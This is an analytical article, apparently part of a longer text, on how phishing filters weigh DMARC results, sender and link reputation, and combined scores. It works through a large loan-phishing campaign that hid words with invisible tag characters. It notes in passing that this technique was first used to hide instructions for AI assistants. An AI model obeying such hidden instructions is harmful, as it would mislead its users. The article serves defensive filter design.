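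Most phishing may not involve a forged address. In PhishPot, a public collection of phishing emails, *PiMRef* found that only 10% forged the sender's address. The other 90% used accounts or domains that the attackers controlled. Some of those emails would have failed DMARC because some attackers don't set up the necessary records, but nothing prevents them from setting them up.

A DMARC pass is therefore weak evidence that a message is safe. Suppose 70% of phishing passes, as in Darktrace's sample, and 89% of legitimate mail does, roughly the rate for all mail in Cloudflare's data. A pass would then multiply the odds that a message is malicious by 0.70/0.89, or about 0.79. This adds −0.24 to the naive Bayes score, about the same as five of the harmless hidden words in the earlier example. Any other result would multiply the odds by 0.30/0.11, or about 2.7. A failure is much stronger evidence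 that a message is malicious if the domain belongs to a bank that signs all its mail and has a reject policy.

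## Sender reputation and the combining of signals

A DMARC pass identifies the domain responsible for a message but doesn't show whether that domain deserves trust. To judge that, a filter needs the domain's reputation, a score based on past behaviour, which hidden text in a new message can't change.

### How a filter builds a reputation

The simplest reputation system is a fixed blocklist of addresses that have sent spam. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* describes a more gradual method, used by filters such as SpamAssassin. It scores a message by how much spam and legitimate mail has come from the same IP address and email address.

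Suppose a filter has received $n$ messages from a sender, of which $s$ were spam. One way to estimate the share of spam to expect from that sender is

$$r = \frac{s + k\,r_0}{n + k}$$

Here $r_0$ is the share of spam the filter assumes for a new sender, and $k$ is the number of messages that assumption counts as. With $r_0 = 0.3$ and $k = 10$, a new sender starts at 30%. A sender with one spam message in 200 scores about 2%, and one whose first 100 messages were all spam scores about 94%.

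The filter can learn which messages were spam from recipients' reports, decoy addresses or its own verdicts. Relying on its own verdicts is risky. If padding makes the text classifier accept 100 phishing emails, the filter records them as legitimate and the attacker's reputation improves.

A filter can keep separate records for addresses, domains and links, and each has its own weakness:

| Reputation of | How an attacker escapes a bad record | Who else may share the record |
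|---|---|---|
| An IP address | Sends from another server | Other customers of the same mailing service |
| A sender's domain | Registers another domain | Everyone with an address at that domain |
| A complete link | Changes any part of it | Nobody, if every recipient gets a different link |
| A link's domain | Moves the page or adds a redirect | Every other page on the same site |

A link can also look suspicious before it has any history. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports 99.24% accuracy for a classifier that uses 16 features of a web address. Without the 11 that describe the address's structure, such as its length and number of subdomains, accuracy fell to 96.73%. Removing the features the paper calls "domain intelligence" had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 98.89%, but this still raised the error rate by almost half,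 from 0.76% to 1.11%.

### First contact and domain age

A filter can also check whether a sender has written to the recipient before. Most phishing comes from strangers, but so do job applications and first invoices from new suppliers.

Suppose 80% of phishing emails and 4% of legitimate ones come from a domain that is new to the recipient. A naive Bayes filter then adds log(0.80/0.04), or about 3, to the phishing score of a message from a new domain. If 2% of all messages are phishing, 71% of those from new domains are still legitimate, so the filter can't block a message for this reason alone.

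A domain's age is also a useful signal, because an attacker who expects to lose a domain within days has little reason to register it years ahead. A filter can look up the registration date even if it has never received mail from the domain. But attackers can register a domain and wait, or take over someone else's. *Active phishing campaign form assembly abuse*, a report by the security company Fortra, describes an attack that used domains dating from 2000 to 2022, all of which a rule about domain age would have treated as established. Fortra suspected that the attackers had compromised them.

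### Fast campaigns and shared services

A sender's reputation takes time to build, and some campaigns end before that happens. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated business fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. At that rate, a reputation system that needed an hour to react would have let through about 22,000 messages. Each organisation received fewer than two messages on average, so its own records would have held almost no evidence of the campaign, and only a provider that handles mail for many organisations could have noticed the pattern.

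An attacker can exploit the same delay by rotating domains, discarding each one after a few hundred messages, before the bad reports arrive. The filter then has to rely on something the domains have in common, such as their servers, links or naming style.

Shared services cause the opposite problem because their sending history is long and mostly good. Fortra's *Meta business support active phishing campaign* describes phishing emails sent through a mass-mailing function of Salesforce, a large business-software company. The emails had the sender name "Meta for Business" and a genuine salesforce.com address. Few providers could block all mail from Salesforce to stop them.

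Links can similarly exploit the reputation of a trusted domain. Microsoft described a phishing email about a ChatGPT subscription whose payment button sent users through a series of legitimate and abused services to the attacker's site. A filter that checked only the first domain would have found nothing wrong. Filters can follow the redirects, but an attacker can try to recognise the scanner and send it to a harmless page.

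The mailing service ActiveCampaign has carried more than one such attack. IRONSCALES's *The Health Supplement That Harvested Credit Cards* describes a French-language advertisement, sent through the service, that reached the chief financial officer of an American financial institution and led to a fraudulent checkout page. The message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. IRONSCALES reports that its product caught it through the malicious link and behavioural analysis.

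### The tag-character campaign

The loan campaign that split words with tag characters used the same service on a much larger scale. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that Microsoft's researchers found the campaign by accident. They had written a signature, a search pattern for a particular feature, to detect instructions hidden for AI assistants.

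| Date in 2026 | Messages that matched the signature |
|---|---|
| 8 February | About 21,000 |
| 9 February | More than 1.3 million |
| 11 February | More than 2.3 million, the first week's peak |
| 26 February | 2.37 million, the overall peak |
| Late March | About 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After 15 May | A sharp drop, with low activity until mid-June |

Light business mail on Sunday 8 February can't explain a sixtyfold rise. The campaign almost stopped every weekend, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk sending.

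On 9 February, the messages came from 148 finance-themed domains, an average of roughly 8,500 messages each. The 20 busiest accounted for about a third of the day's matches. Their names were combinations of only 28 words, including "capital", "boost", "funding" and "guardian". Over the whole campaign, the attacker used hundreds of such domains and replaced them regularly, so many of them probably had little or no history.

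The recipient saw one of these domains in the From line, but ActiveCampaign's servers delivered the message. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the mail came from a single block of 256 IP addresses that is also used for ordinary newsletters. ActiveCampaign also replaces the links in its customers' messages with links through its own tracking domains. A filter that looked up the sending IP address or the link's domain would therefore have found a well-known mailing company. The envelope addresses used subdomains of the finance domains, which satisfies DMARC's relaxed alignment.

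The envelope addresses of the relayed messages contained account numbers, and Microsoft found a small set of these numbers spread across hundreds of the finance domains. A filter that kept a reputation for each account number could have applied an account's bad record on one domain to its messages from another, without penalising ActiveCampaign's other customers.

ActiveCampaign replied that invisible characters don't change its moderation verdicts and that it was working to identify abusive accounts earlier. This doesn't explain how the campaign lasted three months. If its moderation system accepted the loan offers in plain text, it would also have accepted them with invisible characters added. It had probably accepted similar messages before, since The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* reports that Fortra had documented the operation in September 2025. At that time, the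 operation was using ActiveCampaign to send AI-generated phishing emails to people applying for US Small Business Administration loans. The operation continued after the tag characters disappeared.

### The 99% figure

According to Microsoft, layers that did not depend on the tag characters flagged more than 99% of the messages. This supports the idea that a filter can catch a message without recognising its particular trick. It doesn't show that reputation would have been enough, because the layers Microsoft lists also include machine-learning classification of spam and phishing, brand-impersonation detection and authentication checks, alongside sender, address and link reputation. Without a breakdown by layer, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the campaign reputation caught.

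The figure comes from Microsoft's telemetry about its own product. Microsoft does not report whether the filter flagged every message before delivery, or how many legitimate newsletters the same layers flagged.

On the peak day, even 1% would be about 23,700 messages, although the tag-character signature may have caught some of them.

An overall percentage can also hide poor detection at the start of a campaign. Microsoft's description of the first phase implies that every weekday up to 26 February brought at least a million messages. If so, the campaign had sent at least 14 million by then, and 1% of 14 million is 140,000. The other layers could therefore have missed a tenth of the 1.3 million messages on the first day (130,000), when most of the domains may have been unfamiliar, and still have flagged 99% of the total.

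### Combining the signals

*MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), which describes a dataset for phishing research, lists six common sources of evidence: body text, links, attachments, headers, HTML structure and the reputation of outside domains. A filter has to combine all this evidence into one decision.

SpamAssassin scores a message by adding up points from the rules it matches. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, a perceptron (a simple learning algorithm) chose most of the default points, with a target of about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. Administrators can see how many points each rule contributed. Because the points are added, however, a large enough negative score can cancel any warning.

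A trained model can learn that some signals are more informative in combination. A bank's logo and an unfamiliar domain are each harmless alone, but an email with both is suspicious. However, the model also learns patterns that hold only in its training data. If nearly all the ActiveCampaign mail in that data was legitimate, the model may classify the next loan spam sent through ActiveCampaign as legitimate too.

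Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, train separate models for links and text and choose between them for each email. A link classifier first estimates the probability $p$ that the email is spam. The system then calculates the entropy of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1, when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If entropy is below 0.5, which happens when $p$ is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89, the system accepts the link classifier's verdict. Otherwise DistilBERT analyses the text and the system averages the two probabilities. An email without links goes straight to DistilBERT.

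This saves computation but gives an attacker two ways past the filter. If the link looks harmless enough, the system never analyses the text, a weakness that Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge but did not test. An attacker can also add hidden words to lower the average score. If the link classifier returns 0.85 and hidden words lower DistilBERT's result to 0.10, the average is 0.475, which is below the limit of 0.5, so the system accepts the email.

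A fixed rule avoids this by blocking a message whatever its other scores, for example when a link leads to a confirmed phishing page. Padding can't outweigh such a rule, but neither can good evidence that the message is harmless, so the rule's mistakes have to be rare. Microsoft calls tag characters a high-confidence signal, and during the campaign about 96% of the signature's matches came from the finance-themed domains. Before February, though, a rule that blocked every match would have stopped thousands of messages a day, most of them harmless.

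### A worked example with three scores

In the earlier naive Bayes example, the visible text of the bank phishing email scored +6, and 200 hidden words lowered the score to −4. Suppose the filter also adds a sender score and a link score. The look-alike domain `bank-support.example` is new to the recipient, which adds 3, and the link leads to an unknown site, which adds 4. The filter blocks any message with a total above 0.

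The last column shows the total if the text score can't fall below 0, so text can count against a message but never in its favour.

| Phishing email | Text | Sender | Link | Total | Total with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain, no hidden text | +6 | +3 | +4 | +13 | +13 |
| New domain, 200 hidden words | −4 | +3 | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| New domain, 400 hidden words | −14 | +3 | +4 | −7 | +7 |
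| Stolen account, 200 hidden words | −4 | −3 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Stolen account, 200 hidden words, link through a trusted service | −4 | −3 | 0 | −7 | −3 |

With 200 hidden words, the attacker defeats the text score but not the filter, because the hidden words don't change the sender and link scores. However, these two scores only make an attack harder. Without the limit, the attacker can still reach the threshold, but needs 260 hidden words instead of 120.

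Next, the attacker sends the padded email from `maria@university.example`, a stolen account that has exchanged mail with the recipient for years. The sender score changes from +3 to −3, and the message gets through unless the filter limits the text score. If the link also passes through a trusted service, the message gets through even with that limit.

The limit can cause the filter to block genuine messages. An email from a new supplier might score −4 for its text, +3 for first contact and 0 for its link. The filter would accept it at −1 without the limit but block it at +3 with it. A provider could compromise by letting text subtract a point or two. SpamAssassin does something similar, since its word-statistics result triggers a rule with a fixed number of points, however many harmless words the message contains.

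Another way to resist padding is to choose signals that extra words can't dilute. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector for phishing from stolen accounts inside an organisation. Its features include whether the text contains any word that was common in the link text of earlier phishing emails, and how rare the message's rarest link is. Adding harmless words or links to popular sites changes neither feature. Splitting a suspicious word could still hide it from the detector.

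### Whether a DMARC pass should offset suspicious content

The argument for giving credit to reputable senders starts with genuine bank alerts, which can use the same words as phishing emails. "Your account is locked" scores +6 whether the bank or a phisher writes it, and a customer who never receives the bank's warning may be harmed. If nothing about the sender can lower the total, the filter must either block the genuine alert or accept the phishing email too.

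But an attacker can get a DMARC pass by registering a domain and publishing the right records. If the filter subtracted 8 points for every pass, the scores of both the bank's alert and a phishing email from `bank-support.example` would fall to −2.

The filter should therefore base the credit on the domain's history, and give it only when the message passes DMARC. If years of good mail from the bank are worth −8, its alert drops from +6 to −2. The look-alike domain also passes DMARC but has no history, so its email scores +9, with 6 for the text and 3 for first contact.

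An attacker who steals an account also gets the benefit of its history, so even this credit needs conditions. At a university or a webmail provider, the filter should use the record of the individual address, because thousands of strangers share the domain. It can also reduce the credit when a message is unusual for the sender, for example when it links to a site the sender has never linked to before. The filter should not let a good history outweigh a confirmed phishing link or hidden letters inside a bank's name, since an honest sender would almost never include either.

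### When several layers fail together

If four layers each miss 10% of malicious messages and their mistakes are independent, all four miss

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

of them, or one message in 10,000. Real layers aren't independent, because a single decision by the attacker can weaken several of them. In the loan campaign, sending through ActiveCampaign made the IP address, the links and the authentication results all look more like those of ordinary marketing mail. The tag characters made the text harder to classify as well.

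Suppose 5% of malicious messages use a combination of methods that makes each layer miss 90% of them. For each layer to miss 10% of all malicious messages, as before, it must miss about 5.8% of the rest. If the layers' mistakes are independent within each group, the share that all four miss is

$$0.05 \times 0.9^4 + 0.95 \times 0.058^4 \approx 3.3\%$$

That is about 330 times the first estimate, although every layer is as accurate as before. Nearly all the missed messages belong to the difficult 5%, and attackers will send more of these once they learn that the combination works.

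A provider can avoid the mistake by counting the malicious messages that every layer missed, instead of multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. The count will be too low, because the provider learns about such messages only if someone reports them.

### Tests that remove one layer

Removing a layer and running the filter again is a more direct way to measure what that layer contributes. SpamAssassin's developers have done this for years as part of setting its scores. Its network tests query outside services, such as blocklists of sending addresses and link domains, so removing these tests takes away much of the filter's information about reputation. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* lists four configurations, one for each combination of network tests and word statistics turned on or off.

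According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sort their own mail by hand, roughly a million messages in total, and run the complete filter on it. The developers then delete the results of the network tests, the word statistics or both from the logs and calculate a new set of scores for each configuration.

The table shows three pairs of results at the default threshold of 5.0, all without word statistics.

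| Results | Spam missed without network tests | Spam missed with them | False positives without | False positives with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, July 2009 | 20.18% | 0.46% | 0.91% | 0.44% |
| Apache, undated | 23.61% | 10.30% | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| Apache, undated, about a million messages | 20.11% | 17.26% | 0.59% | 0.65% |

According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Using network tests to increase accuracy*, network tests typically halve the amount of missed spam. The second pair fits that description, but Apache reports a reduction of 98% in the 2009 results and only 14% in the third pair. The 2009 figure may be too favourable, because if the volunteers ran the tests some time after the mail arrived, the blocklists could have added senders that were unknown on the day.

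In these tests, the developers recalculated the remaining scores after removing a layer, so the other rules could partly make up for its loss. But when an attacker defeats the reputation layer by using a trusted mailing service, the filter keeps its old scores and may subtract points for the service's good reputation.

Berjawi and colleagues tested links and text separately on a mixed collection and on two outside collections of malicious mail, and reported the results as F1 scores.

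| Version | Mixed collection | Phishing emails, 2015–2025 | Spam-trap emails, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Text only | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The text contributed most to the classifier's performance, so an attack on the text could do the most damage. The links-only version probably looks worse than it should, because it also had to judge emails without links. The text results on the two outside collections may be too high. All the legitimate mail there came from the Enron collection and is much older than the malicious mail, so a classifier could partly be detecting the age of the writing.

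No published test appears to have removed a filter's layers one at a time while it processed mail with hidden text. Microsoft could run such a test on the loan campaign by recalculating its verdicts without reputation, then without text classification, then without authentication. The results would show how much of the 99% depended on each layer.
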